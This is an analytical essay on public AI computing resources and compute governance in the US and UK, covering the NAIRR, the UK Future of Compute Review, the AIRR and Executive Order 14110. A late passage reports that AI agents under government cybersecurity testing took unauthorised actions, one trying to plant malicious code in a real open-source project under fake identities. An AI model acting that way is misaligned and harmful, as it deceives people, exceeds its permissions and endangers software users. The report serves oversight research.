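GovAI was right about the leading companies but not about many others. In July 2022, weeks after GovAI's submission, a research collaboration, BigScience, released the language model BLOOM for anyone to download. BigScience had used a public supercomputer, partly funded by the French government, to train the kind of model that GovAI wanted the NAIRR to be able to host.

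Companies also released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI, GovAI's main example of a company that kept its models behind an API, released two open-weight models in August 2025. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still kept their most capable models closed in 2026.

Academics turned to finished models, as GovAI had expected and Hao and colleagues' count of papers showed. But much of this work did not have to go through a company's API, because the models' weights were open. Researchers who have the weights can examine every part of a model and return to the same version a year later.

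Open-weight models only partly weaken the case for GovAI's platform, because many researchers cannot run the largest ones. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, more than the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A public facility could run one copy for hundreds of research groups, which would otherwise each need their own hardware. Restricting access to that copy would do little to prevent misuse, since anyone with enough hardware could download and run the same model.

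Researchers cannot tell whether a closed model is safe by studying an open one. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection allowed outside researchers to do. Several developers offered fine-tuning through an API, as GovAI had hoped, and some gave researchers cheaper access. But researchers often could not get the base model (the version before the developer trains it to behave as a product) or examine the filters around the model. None of the leading developers shared their training data. Most also disclosed too little about changes to their models, which made experiments hard to repeat.

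The companies decided who received special access, so they could favour research that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They could also suspend researchers for breaking the terms of service, even when the breach was part of testing a model's safeguards. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that policymakers create an access programme with an independent body between companies and researchers. The programme resembles GovAI's platform but addresses the problem of consent more directly, because a company would no longer choose its own examiners.

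European rules now cover part of what was proposed. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but Harrington and Vermeulen noted that it set no minimum conditions for outside research. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, agreeing to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, although the companies still assess the evaluators' applications themselves.

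## The UK Future of Compute Review of March 2023 and the response from AI governance researchers

In the summer of 2022, GovAI sent its proposals to London as well as Washington. On 13 June, while the US Task Force was still collecting comments on its interim report, Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, launched a review of Britain's computing needs. Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering at Cambridge and a vice president of research at Google, led the review. The UK government's *Chancellor launches review of UK's advanced computing at London Tech Week* lists three goals for it, none of which mentions regulation. Ghahramani was to work out what computing Britain would need over the next decade, find cost-effective ways to give researchers and companies competitive access to it, and explain how it would serve the government's plans for science and security.

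Four panel members joined him that September, according to the UK government's *Independent expert panel appointed for Future of Compute Review*. Anne Trefethen was a professor of scientific computing at Oxford, and Graham Spittle was dean of innovation at Edinburgh and a former IBM executive. Shaheen Sayed worked for the consultancy Accenture, and Sue Daley worked for techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Three of the five people leading the review held posts in industry, and none worked mainly on AI safety.

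### The evidence of 2022

The call for evidence closed on 5 August 2022. The Stack's *HMG wants your views on the "future of compute"* lists the call's twelve questions, which were mostly about users, machines and purchasing. The seventh was about what risks the growing use of compute would bring and how to reduce them, so AI governance researchers could write about risk in their responses even though the review's goals did not include it.

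Heim and Anderljung repeated GovAI's requests for structured access to models and for stricter review of larger compute grants. They also asked why the government should give researchers computing time rather than money to spend on chips, data or a programmer. They suggested that university purchasing rules might make computing hard to buy, that academics might drift towards theory if they had a free choice, and that one national buyer could negotiate lower prices. They left the question open for Ghahramani's panel, which never compared the two options, although people who gave evidence to the panel raised a lack of skills more often than any other problem. CSET's American survey had found something similar.

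A second submission, *Future of compute review—submission of evidence* (2022), came from Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks, with Shahar Avin and Katherine Collins of Cambridge and Jack Clark and Jared Mueller of Anthropic. They wanted more compute for academics, especially those working on AI safety, security and socially useful applications. They argued that whoever has large-scale compute shapes what AI developers work on, and that academics have different incentives from companies.

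They also wanted the government to monitor and govern all use of compute in AI development, in tiers based on the amount used. Officials knew too little about where AI might cause harm and had few means of preventing it, and compute could help with both problems. The proposal went further than GovAI's recommendation on tiers, which covered only compute that the government itself provided. Anthropic was one of the companies that would be monitored, which makes its employees' support more notable, though a well-funded company can bear the cost of new rules more easily than a small competitor.

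### How far behind Britain was

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* came out on 6 March 2023. In 2005 Britain and Japan had been level in supercomputing, behind only the United States. By November 2022 Britain ranked tenth, with 1.3% of the world's capacity. Its most powerful public machine, ARCHER2, ran at about 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ranked 28th. Frontier, the leading American machine, was 56 times as powerful.

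These figures come from the Top500, a ranking based on results that supercomputer owners submit, so they omit many of the private clusters on which companies train AI. The panel's count of AI chips is more useful here. British researchers had access to 984 NVIDIA A100s across three public facilities. Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, had about 14,000, and Meta used 21,400 in 2022.

In 2020 researchers from Imperial College London and DeepMind found a way to use neural networks to calculate how molecules behave. They needed 850,000 GPU-hours, which they received on a German supercomputer. The same project would have occupied all 984 British A100s for 36 days. Using machines abroad was about to become harder, because Britain would lose direct access to the European Union's next generation of supercomputers.

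The panel had weaker evidence that the shortage was driving AI researchers out of universities and out of the country, and it called that evidence anecdotal. One of its headline figures was also too high. It stated that the compute needed for the largest machine-learning models had grown 10 billion times in ten years, which implies a doubling about every three and a half months. Elsewhere in the same report it put the doubling time at five to six months. At six months, ten years of growth would come to a factor of about one million:

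2²⁰ ≈ 1 million

The larger figure apparently follows OpenAI's older analysis, which the panel also cited. Public supercomputers grew far more slowly than either rate, so the mistake does not change the panel's argument much.

### Two kinds of machine

The panel made ten recommendations and asked the government to treat them as a package.

| Recommendation | Main targets |
|---|---|
| 1. A national strategy | A ten-year vision in 2023 and a plan for delivering it by spring 2024 |
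| 2. A national coordinating body | In place in 2024 |
| 3. Wider use of compute, especially by small companies | No numerical target |
| 4. An exascale supercomputer | At least 250 petaflops immediately and at least one exaflop by 2026 |
| 5. Better access to cloud computing | A project in 2025 to make it easier to move work between systems |
| 6. An AI Research Resource (AIRR) | At least 3,000 top-specification AI chips by summer 2023 |
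| 7. Less environmental harm | Guidance and purchasing rules for efficient machines |
| 8. More skilled people | Training programmes alongside every investment in machines |
| 9. Better security | Principles developed with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| 10. International partnerships | Continued access to foreign machines and possible joint purchases |

Recommendations 4 and 6 called for the largest new machines. The panel wanted an exascale computer, which performs at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, mainly for general science and engineering, such as climate models, fusion research and the simulation of a complete jet engine. Frontier, a US exascale computer, had cost about $600 million. The panel proposed building the British machine in two stages so that researchers would have time to adapt their software.

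The AIRR would be a separate and smaller facility for AI. The two are hard to compare by speed because scientific simulation usually needs precise arithmetic, while AI can use much less precision. Leonardo, for example, reached 175 petaflops in the supercomputer ranking but 10 exaflops, 57 times as many, in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. The panel wanted AI chips in the exascale machine too, but AI researchers would have had to share them with the machine's other users and wait until 2026 for the full system.

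The AIRR's 3,000 chips would have roughly quadrupled the national supply. The panel compared the plan with BLOOM, which French researchers had trained on 384 A100s for about four months:

384 chips × 120 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.1 million GPU-hours

If the new chips were A100s, all 3,000 together could do the same work in 15 days, or train one of the largest models of early 2022 in 26 days. But the panel also expected the AIRR to support exploratory work by every AI researcher in Britain, and no one else could have used it while one team trained such a model. The panel said it had considered existing supply, foreign investment and the needs of British researchers, but it did not show how these led to 3,000. Anthropic had suggested that the American public sector would need about 100,000 chips to compete with private laboratories.

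The panel preferred a mixture of owned and rented machines, as the US Task Force had. Commercial clouds could meet urgent demand while the government built its own facilities. Any British organisation, including companies, would be able to apply for large projects.

### What the panel said about risk

The panel discussed the dangers of AI in one paragraph. It wrote that "compute-intensive applications of AI pose novel risks" and that the government "may wish to consider how this research undergoes ethics and safety oversight". It suggested that public investment in compute could fund research into technical ways to monitor the use of compute for training and running advanced models, some of which might have both civilian and military uses.

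Two other passages concern oversight. The panel warned that academics who depended on companies for compute were losing their independence, and that this had consequences for safety research. It also wanted public facilities to offer a platform where companies could give selected users structured access to their private models, which was close to what GovAI had requested.

None of this appeared in the panel's ten recommendations. No official had to act on it, and it had no deadline or budget. The panel did specify when the government should publish its strategy and how many chips it should buy.

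### The response from AI governance researchers

Later that month Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called the report "a missed opportunity to lead in compute governance". The two British researchers wrote the response with Heim, Anderljung and Girish Sastry (then at OpenAI), and none of them wrote on behalf of GovAI. They welcomed the AIRR, which several of them had supported in evidence, but objected that the panel had planned a large increase in computing power without saying how to govern its most dangerous uses.

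They had four requests:

- The AIRR should use tiered access, with proof of responsible use or outside review for larger grants.
- AI companies should report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them. Willing companies could start with a voluntary pilot.
- Cloud providers should carry out KYC checks on their very largest AI customers, perhaps comparing names with a blacklist or investigating whether a customer would use the compute to abuse human rights.
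- The AIRR should give academics access to private companies' most advanced models through an API, as well as computing time.

The first and last requests concerned the public facility the panel had proposed. The other two would have regulated private companies, and Britain could have adopted them without buying any chips.

Whittlestone and colleagues thought the moment was right. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, and the behaviour of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had alarmed the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that governments should know about training runs above a certain scale. Whittlestone and colleagues said the panel's paragraph on risk had no practical recommendations attached. This was a little unfair, since the panel had at least suggested research on monitoring, though a suggestion that the government "may wish to consider" something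 is easy to ignore. They also passed over the panel's support for structured access.

### Would the rules have left most research alone?

Whittlestone and colleagues argued that their proposals need not affect most economically useful computing, or even most AI research. The rules would apply only to leading companies' large, general-purpose models. They expected know-your-customer checks to involve a handful of customers.

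Whether that is true depends on the threshold, and they did not give one. The US government chose 10²⁶ FLOP for its reporting rule seven months later. Using the same assumptions about A100s as before, the entire AIRR that the panel proposed would have produced this much in a year:

3,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 4.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The whole facility would have needed almost nine years to reach the American threshold. No academic using it could have come close, so the claim was correct for that threshold.

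A lower threshold would have covered more people every year. A UK government evidence paper on compute reports that developers released 30 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2022 and 165 in 2024, which is still very few compared with the tens of thousands of papers that AI researchers publish. The proposed AIRR could have trained a model with 10²³ FLOP in about three days. A government that set the threshold there in 2023 and never changed it would soon have been collecting reports on fairly ordinary research.

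The claim does not fit tiered access. Under that proposal, the extra review would apply to users of the AIRR, mostly academics and small companies, rather than to the leading companies that the response described. If the top tier began at one-tenth of the compute used for the largest models of early 2022, 3,000 A100s would reach that threshold in less than three days. Most users would still receive far less compute than that, so the burden would fall on a minority of public researchers.

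The response also argued that rules for AI compute would not affect other scientists' simulations, because AI mostly runs on specialised chips. This was already becoming less true in 2023. Ghahramani had written in his introduction that the different kinds of computing were converging, and the panel wanted the exascale machine to contain AI chips for that reason. A rule for everyone who uses a GPU would apply to climate scientists and chemists. Reporting rules can instead use the amount of compute in a single AI training run, which is a much better test than the type of chip.

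KYC checks can also be evaded. A provider can easily see which customers rent thousands of chips, but a customer can avoid the check by dividing the work among several providers. To prevent this, providers would have to collect information about smaller customers or share customer information with each other. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) later returned to the role compute providers could play as intermediaries in AI regulation.

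### Why a review of supply might leave regulation out

The panel had good reasons not to recommend laws for AI companies. The government had asked it about the supply of compute, and another part of government was preparing a white paper on AI regulation, which the panel mentioned. Reporting and KYC rules would have needed a regulator, legal powers and consultation with the companies affected. The panel was chosen for its knowledge of supercomputers, so it was badly placed to design such rules, which would also have covered Ghahramani's employer.

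Public computing in Britain was also too small to pose much danger. Training one of the largest models of early 2022 would have occupied all 984 A100s for 79 days without interruption. A foreign laboratory or a British company renting chips abroad was far more likely to build a dangerous model, and conditions on British academics would not have affected either.

These reasons are much weaker for tiered access, which needs no law. The panel had already made proposals about who should receive time on the AIRR, and its recommendations on carbon emissions, training and cybersecurity went well beyond the supply of machines. It could easily have added a sentence to recommendation 6 asking the AIRR's operator to review the largest projects for risk. This would have taken little effort before the machine existed, and the panel had read two submissions that explained why such a review might be useful.

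The case for including the fourth request was just as good. The panel had accepted the idea of a platform for private models, so it only had to move the proposal from the body of the report to the list at the end.

### Pledges, a cancellation and a revival

On the day the review was published, ministers told Parliament that they would carry out two of its most important recommendations at once and answer the others "in due course", as Hansard records. The Spring Budget nine days later promised about £900 million for the exascale computer and the AIRR. In *ICT*, a written answer to Parliament, the science minister, George Freeman (2023), added that the money depended on approval of a business case.

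Scientists had learned to be cautious about such promises. Coveney wrote in *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute* that it was unclear whether the government intended to build a separate AI machine. He recalled that in 2010 a research council had announced that Britain would have no national supercomputer after 2012. After he and others protested, a minister found about £600 million for supercomputing, but the momentum disappeared when the minister left office.

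The AI machine did turn out to be separate from the exascale machine. The government chose Bristol as the site of the AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI (UK government, *Bristol set to host UK's most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation*). Edinburgh became the preferred site for the exascale machine, according to *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*, from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most British research. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers tripled the AIRR's budget from £100 million to £300 million (UKRI, *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*). Of this, £225 million was for Isambard-AI (University of Bristol, *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol*, 2023).

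By then, eight months after Whittlestone and colleagues complained that the panel had neglected safety, ministers were giving it as one of their reasons for spending money on the AIRR. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* described the AIRR as a way to help researchers make the most advanced models safe. It also named the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that tested such models and soon became the AI Safety Institute. In a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the government said the machines would let users analyse advanced models and test safety features. This safety rationale concerned what researchers would do with the machines and put no new conditions on people who might build something dangerous with them.

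Isambard-AI has 5,448 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, has 1,024 GPUs from Intel. Together they have more than twice the 3,000 chips that the panel requested. The panel wanted the AIRR in place by summer 2023, but the machines arrived late. In April 2025 a minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that both would be fully operational that summer (Clark 2025, *Data Centres*).

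In August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled the £800 million exascale computer planned for Edinburgh, along with £500 million of further spending on AI computing, saying that the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it. Isambard-AI went ahead because its funding was already in place. UKRI still listed exascale computing as an aim and prepared for a later budget.

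The UK government restored the funding within a year. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025 set out up to £2 billion of spending, including up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh and more than £1 billion to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. The panel had reported that an exascale machine takes about 18 months to build after the government signs a contract, so the cancellation had made the 2026 deadline almost impossible to meet. The roadmap also came more than a year later than the panel had wanted.

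Twentyfold growth in five years means doubling about every 14 months, which is fast for a public facility but slower than growth in the industry it serves. If the compute used to train notable models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold over the same period.

The government has also returned to renting computing power. In 2026 it was looking for a single broker to add existing commercial clouds, most of them American, to the national resource, according to Information Matters in *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*. This is a quick way to expand, and the panel had recommended using commercial clouds when public machines were not ready. However, the AI Now Institute's objection to renting applies again.

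### Who uses the AIRR, and on what conditions

Applicants can now choose among several routes, which differ mainly in the size of the award. The GH200 has a top speed in AI work of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation:

1 GPU-hour = 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

| Route | Intended users | Award | Compute on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP |
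| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies developing a product | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months | 2.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| Innovator | Research teams and start-ups with larger projects | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months | 0.7 to 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Sovereign AI | A small number of selected start-ups | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The first two limits come from UKRI's calls for applications, titled *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Zenith is a newer machine that appears in these calls in place of Dawn. The size of the Innovator awards comes from Startup Mag, and the limit for start-ups comes from Sovereign AI, a government unit that supports British AI companies.

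Even a full Gateway award is far more than the few hundred GPU-hours that academics surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues typically had for one experiment.

Every project must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country, and access must comply with subsidy law, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Rapid Access is open only to registered British businesses. UKRI guidance promises them small amounts of compute with "a minimum amount of friction", roughly the light treatment GovAI had proposed for small allocations.

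UKRI expects applicants for the larger Innovator awards to have used a smaller award first. If they haven't, it treats the first month as a trial and holds back the rest of the GPU-hours until the team has shown that its project works at scale, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. These conditions protect an expensive machine from people who cannot use it well, but a team that meets them may still be building something harmful.

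The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, an early call for projects on Isambard-AI, used similar criteria. A panel of AI researchers judged whether a project matched the government's priority area, whether it was ambitious or impossible without the machine, and whether the team had already done frontier research on GPUs. The criteria did not include a risk review, even though they favoured the groups whose models might need one.

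The government then opened the AIRR more widely to start-ups, with access worth about £20 million a year, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, by Mark Tarre (2026), reported that the London company Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI in April 2026 to train a coding model. The programme's investment arm also secured an option to take part in Cosine's next funding round. At 40% utilisation, Cosine's award provides about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the training compute of the largest models of early 2022. Four years earlier, GovAI had wanted public projects on that scale to have outside audits and a plan for safe release.

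Demand was far greater than supply. By June 2026 start-ups had sent in more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Every chip in Isambard-AI would have to run for 17 months to provide that much, though applicants probably ask for more than they need when the machine is free. The government doubled the compute available to start-ups in the programme.

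Together, the applications come to just under 10²⁶ FLOP, the American threshold for a single training run, so a British rule at that level would not have affected any of these companies.

### What became of the four requests

The government and UKRI adopted the structure of tiered access but not its main purpose. Larger awards involve more checks, but the published checks that increase with award size assess whether a project is feasible and worthwhile. Individual reviewers may still ask about safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studied public compute in several countries, has since advised governments to explore conditions on users' access.

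Britain did not require companies to report large training runs. The United States was the first to require such reports, in the executive order of October 2023, and Britain still had no dedicated AI law in late 2026. The British government relied on voluntary cooperation between leading companies and the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. When a company lets the Institute test a model before release, the government learns that the model exists, but usually after the training run that a reporting rule would have covered.

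**KYC checks** went the same way. American officials proposed them for cloud providers, while British policy concentrated on supplying compute to customers.

The fourth request, **access to private models**, was partly met, but for the AI Security Institute rather than for academics. The Institute has tested several companies' models before release, while academics received computing time, which does not give them access to closed models. According to techUK, which asked for more detail, the 2025 roadmap also set aside AIRR allocations for the Institute and for Sovereign AI. The Institute's share is probably most useful for experiments and for testing open-weight models, since closed models usually run on their developers' machines.

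The Institute's access proved fragile in 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September that the Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to get it approved. The Institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off some safeguards, and investigators found no harm outside the test. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted outside scrutiny in order to make discoveries of this kind. Weeks later Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without first letting the Institute test it. The company said it was working to widen access.

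Universities have even less to rely on. In the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, the two sides said they would explore ways for British universities and start-ups to use Anthropic's systems, but this statement of intent gives researchers no right to use them. Even a company's consent may not be enough to secure access. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes how American export controls temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, before the US government partly lifted the restrictions.

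## The US executive order of October 2023: training reports and a research pilot in one text

Two days before British ministers tripled the AIRR's budget at Bletchley Park, President Biden signed an order that dealt with both public compute and the oversight of large training runs. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and also covers visas, patents, synthetic DNA and much else. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce in section 4.2 to collect reports on the largest AI models and computing clusters, and to propose rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. He told the director of the NSF in section 5.2 to start a pilot of the NAIRR. The reporting requirement and the pilot were both due to start within 90 days.

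Two limits on executive orders affected the October 2023 order: a president can use one to direct federal agencies only within powers and budgets that Congress has already approved, and the next president can cancel it.

### Reports on models and clusters

For the reports, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. Companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or intended to, had to tell the government about:

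- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the finished model's weights, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done about any problems

NIST, the government's standards institute, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

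The reporting duty covered planned training, so officials could learn about a model before it existed, which is earlier than Britain's AI Security Institute usually does. But the order did not introduce licensing, and Commerce could not stop a training run because of a worrying report.

Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its abilities. The model had to have at least tens of billions of weights and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. A developer can hardly know a model's abilities before training it, so the order also set provisional thresholds based on compute, which Commerce could later change.

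| What a developer or owner had to report | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | A top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second |

The first and third thresholds fit together. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just large enough to report could finish a model just large enough to report in about a month:

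10²⁶ operations ÷ (10²⁰ operations a second × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The cluster threshold is ambiguous because the order did not specify the precision of the arithmetic. Brundage and colleagues had warned of this problem in 2020. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit precision, so the threshold could mean about 100,000 of these chips or about 50,000.

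The threshold for biological models was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. This was in line with Heim and Anderljung's advice that thresholds should differ between fields. On A100s, 10²³ operations take about 230,000 GPU-hours, or ten days on a thousand chips. The Task Force had planned to give its largest teams eleven times as many GPU-hours.

A university team that trained such a model would still not have had to report it, because the order required model reports only from "companies". But the rule on computing clusters applied to any organisation or individual, so a university or public supercomputing centre would have had to report a large enough cluster.

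### Foreign customers of American clouds

Biden based the cloud rules on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks. The Commerce Department was to propose requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who rented computing power to train a very large model. Providers would also have to stop supplying foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information about their own customers. Provisionally, the rules covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the reporting threshold. They would not have covered a customer who spread the run over several smaller data centres.

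A second proposal was an ordinary KYC rule. It would require foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer who opened an account, and to record the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses. It had no compute threshold, so it would have covered many small customers, but only foreign ones. Whittlestone and colleagues had proposed checks in Britain for very large customers from any country.

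The two rules would have helped to close the gap in export controls that let foreign customers rent computing power from chips they could not buy, but they offered little help in checking what American developers told the government. Cloud companies could have confirmed or contradicted those developers' reports, but the order did not require them to.

### Whether the order linked the two aims

The paragraph on the NAIRR pilot directed the NSF to follow the Task Force's recommendations and bring together computing, data, models and training from federal agencies and private organisations. Agencies had 45 days to list what they could contribute and describe the "benefits and risks" of each resource. The order did not call for an assessment of the risks of the projects that would use them.

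| | Section 4.2 | Section 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Secretary of Commerce | Director of the NSF |
| People affected | AI companies, owners of very large clusters, cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Researchers and the organisations that supply them |
| Means | Compulsory reports and proposed regulations | Shared use of existing and donated resources |
| Use of a compute threshold | Yes | No |

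The reporting rule in section 4.2 and the paragraph on the pilot do not refer to each other. Other passages come closer to connecting them. Biden said the measures in section 5.2, which include the pilot, were partly meant to promote safe and trustworthy AI. He also told Commerce to work with the NSF on testbeds for AI safety, and asked all agencies to address risks from "concentrated control of key inputs", which include computing power according to the order's opening principles. The administration therefore treated concentration as a problem for competition, but the order never discusses how this relates to its reporting rule, which was practical largely because so few companies trained models on that scale.

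The government could easily have connected the training reports and the research pilot. The NSF could have reserved part of the pilot for researchers repeating the companies' red-team tests, or applied the stricter review that GovAI had recommended for large grants. Commerce could have shared some of the reported results with those researchers. Instead, the companies reported only to the federal government, and the pilot gave researchers computing time but no new information about unreleased models.

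### What survived the revocation

Commerce began collecting information from developers in early 2024. It proposed the cloud rules in January 2024 and a permanent system of quarterly reports in September, but had finished neither when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked the order that day, according to the annotated US Code on Counsel Stack. He soon signed a replacement, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directing his advisers to review every policy, rule and other action taken under the old order.

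The reporting duty had therefore lasted about a year. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, so for most of that year the duty mattered mainly for models companies were planning.

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Biden's order extended that policy to resellers. Trump's order remained in place after Biden's was revoked.

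The government also kept an office for testing models, Biden's AI Safety Institute, which under Trump became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, and that a House committee voted unanimously in June to establish it in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Without the reporting rule, the office depends mainly on companies to volunteer information about unreleased models.

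An NSF spokesman confirmed in 2025 that the NAIRR pilot was still running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The pilot was easier to keep than the training reports because it placed no duties on companies. The NSF also did not need the order to allocate time on its own computers, whereas Commerce had no reporting rule of its own.

### What the pilot offered

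The NSF launched the pilot on 24 January 2024, exactly a year after the Task Force published its plan and four days before Biden's deadline. insideHPC's *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) lists 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations as partners. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, later gave the numbers as 13 and 28.

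Most of the public computing came from machines that already existed. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* names Delta, Frontera, Bridges-2, Expanse, Anvil and Neocortex, all at American universities or their supercomputing centres. It also names CloudBank, the programme for renting commercial clouds that Ho and colleagues had wanted to expand. The pilot gave AI researchers one place to apply for these systems. It did much less to increase the country's total supply of computing, and other scientists could not use the hours that went to the pilot.

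Companies supplied the rest. NVIDIA promised $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million of cloud credits. These are the donors' own valuations, and a cloud company can usually provide computing for less than it charges customers. OpenAI offered up to $1 million of credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and effects on society. Anthropic gave 10 climate change researchers API access to its Claude model, according to FedScoop.

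These donations fulfilled part of GovAI's proposal for structured access, but the donors decided how much to give and, in some cases, what the donations could be used for. A climate scientist who uses Claude to analyse data is not studying Claude itself, and OpenAI's credits were closer to what GovAI wanted. However, a company can stop paying for such research, as Brundage and colleagues had warned.

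Supply also limited how quickly the pilot could grow. MeriTalk reported that, before the launch, the NSF expected to support about 25 to 50 research projects at first, with staff matching each request to a suitable resource. The first call offered time on government-supported machines and some federal datasets. Cloud computing and access to trained models were to follow in late March, but NSF's *NAIRR Pilot*, a set of slides for applicants, marked that second stage as "pending system and funding availability". In May 2024 the NSF announced the first 35 projects, a number in the lower half of its forecast range.

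In its first two and a half years the pilot reached about 900 research and teaching teams, up from 35. That is still far below the Task Force's plan, under which the first machines alone could have served 50,000 people. Even if every team had 20 members, which is high for a research group but low for a large class, the pilot would have reached 18,000 people.

### Safety research and results

The NSF made safe, secure and trustworthy AI one of the pilot's first research themes, along with health care and the environment. At a planning meeting before the launch, the NSF said later workshops would help set guidelines for responsible use of the pilot and for the safety of research done on it. This scope was broader than the Task Force's main concern, protecting data, and could have included the dangers of a finished model. However, guidelines for all users differ from the tiered review that GovAI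 had proposed.

It is hard to judge how much safety research the pilot made possible. A theme in a call for proposals shows only what the NSF wanted to support, and a researcher may describe ordinary work on accuracy as work on trustworthy AI. A useful count would separate projects that tested a leading model from those that studied a small one, and show which could not have happened without the pilot.

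The same problem affects claims about the pilot as a whole. Counts of partners and teams show the pilot's reach, but not what would have happened without it. The Task Force had wanted an outside evaluator to deal with this, but Biden's order did not require any evaluation of the pilot. In 2026 the University of California San Diego called the pilot successful, but it did so while announcing that it had won the contract to run the next stage, so its judgement should carry little weight.

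### The CREATE AI Act

Congress had begun work on a permanent NAIRR before Biden's order. On 27 July 2023, Senator Martin Heinrich and three colleagues introduced the *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023), which was based on the Task Force's plan. Axios (2024) reported that a Senate committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024 and a House committee approved its counterpart that September, which made it ready for a vote in both chambers. Neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended in January 2025, so supporters had to reintroduce it.

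Obernolte and Representative Don Beyer reintroduced the House bill in March 2025, and Heinrich and three other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) in April 2026. The House committee approved its version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's page on the House bill, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), still listed that vote as the latest action in early September.

The sponsors repeated the arguments of 2020. Obernolte warned that advanced research might soon happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, Roll Call reported. Senator Todd Young spoke of competition with China, and Senator Cory Booker wanted to prevent a few large companies from shaping the field alone, according to FedScoop. Industry groups also supported the bill. The committee was unanimous and there was little visible opposition, so the main obstacle seems to be finding time and money for the bill.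 The law that created the Task Force had passed only as part of the annual defence act.

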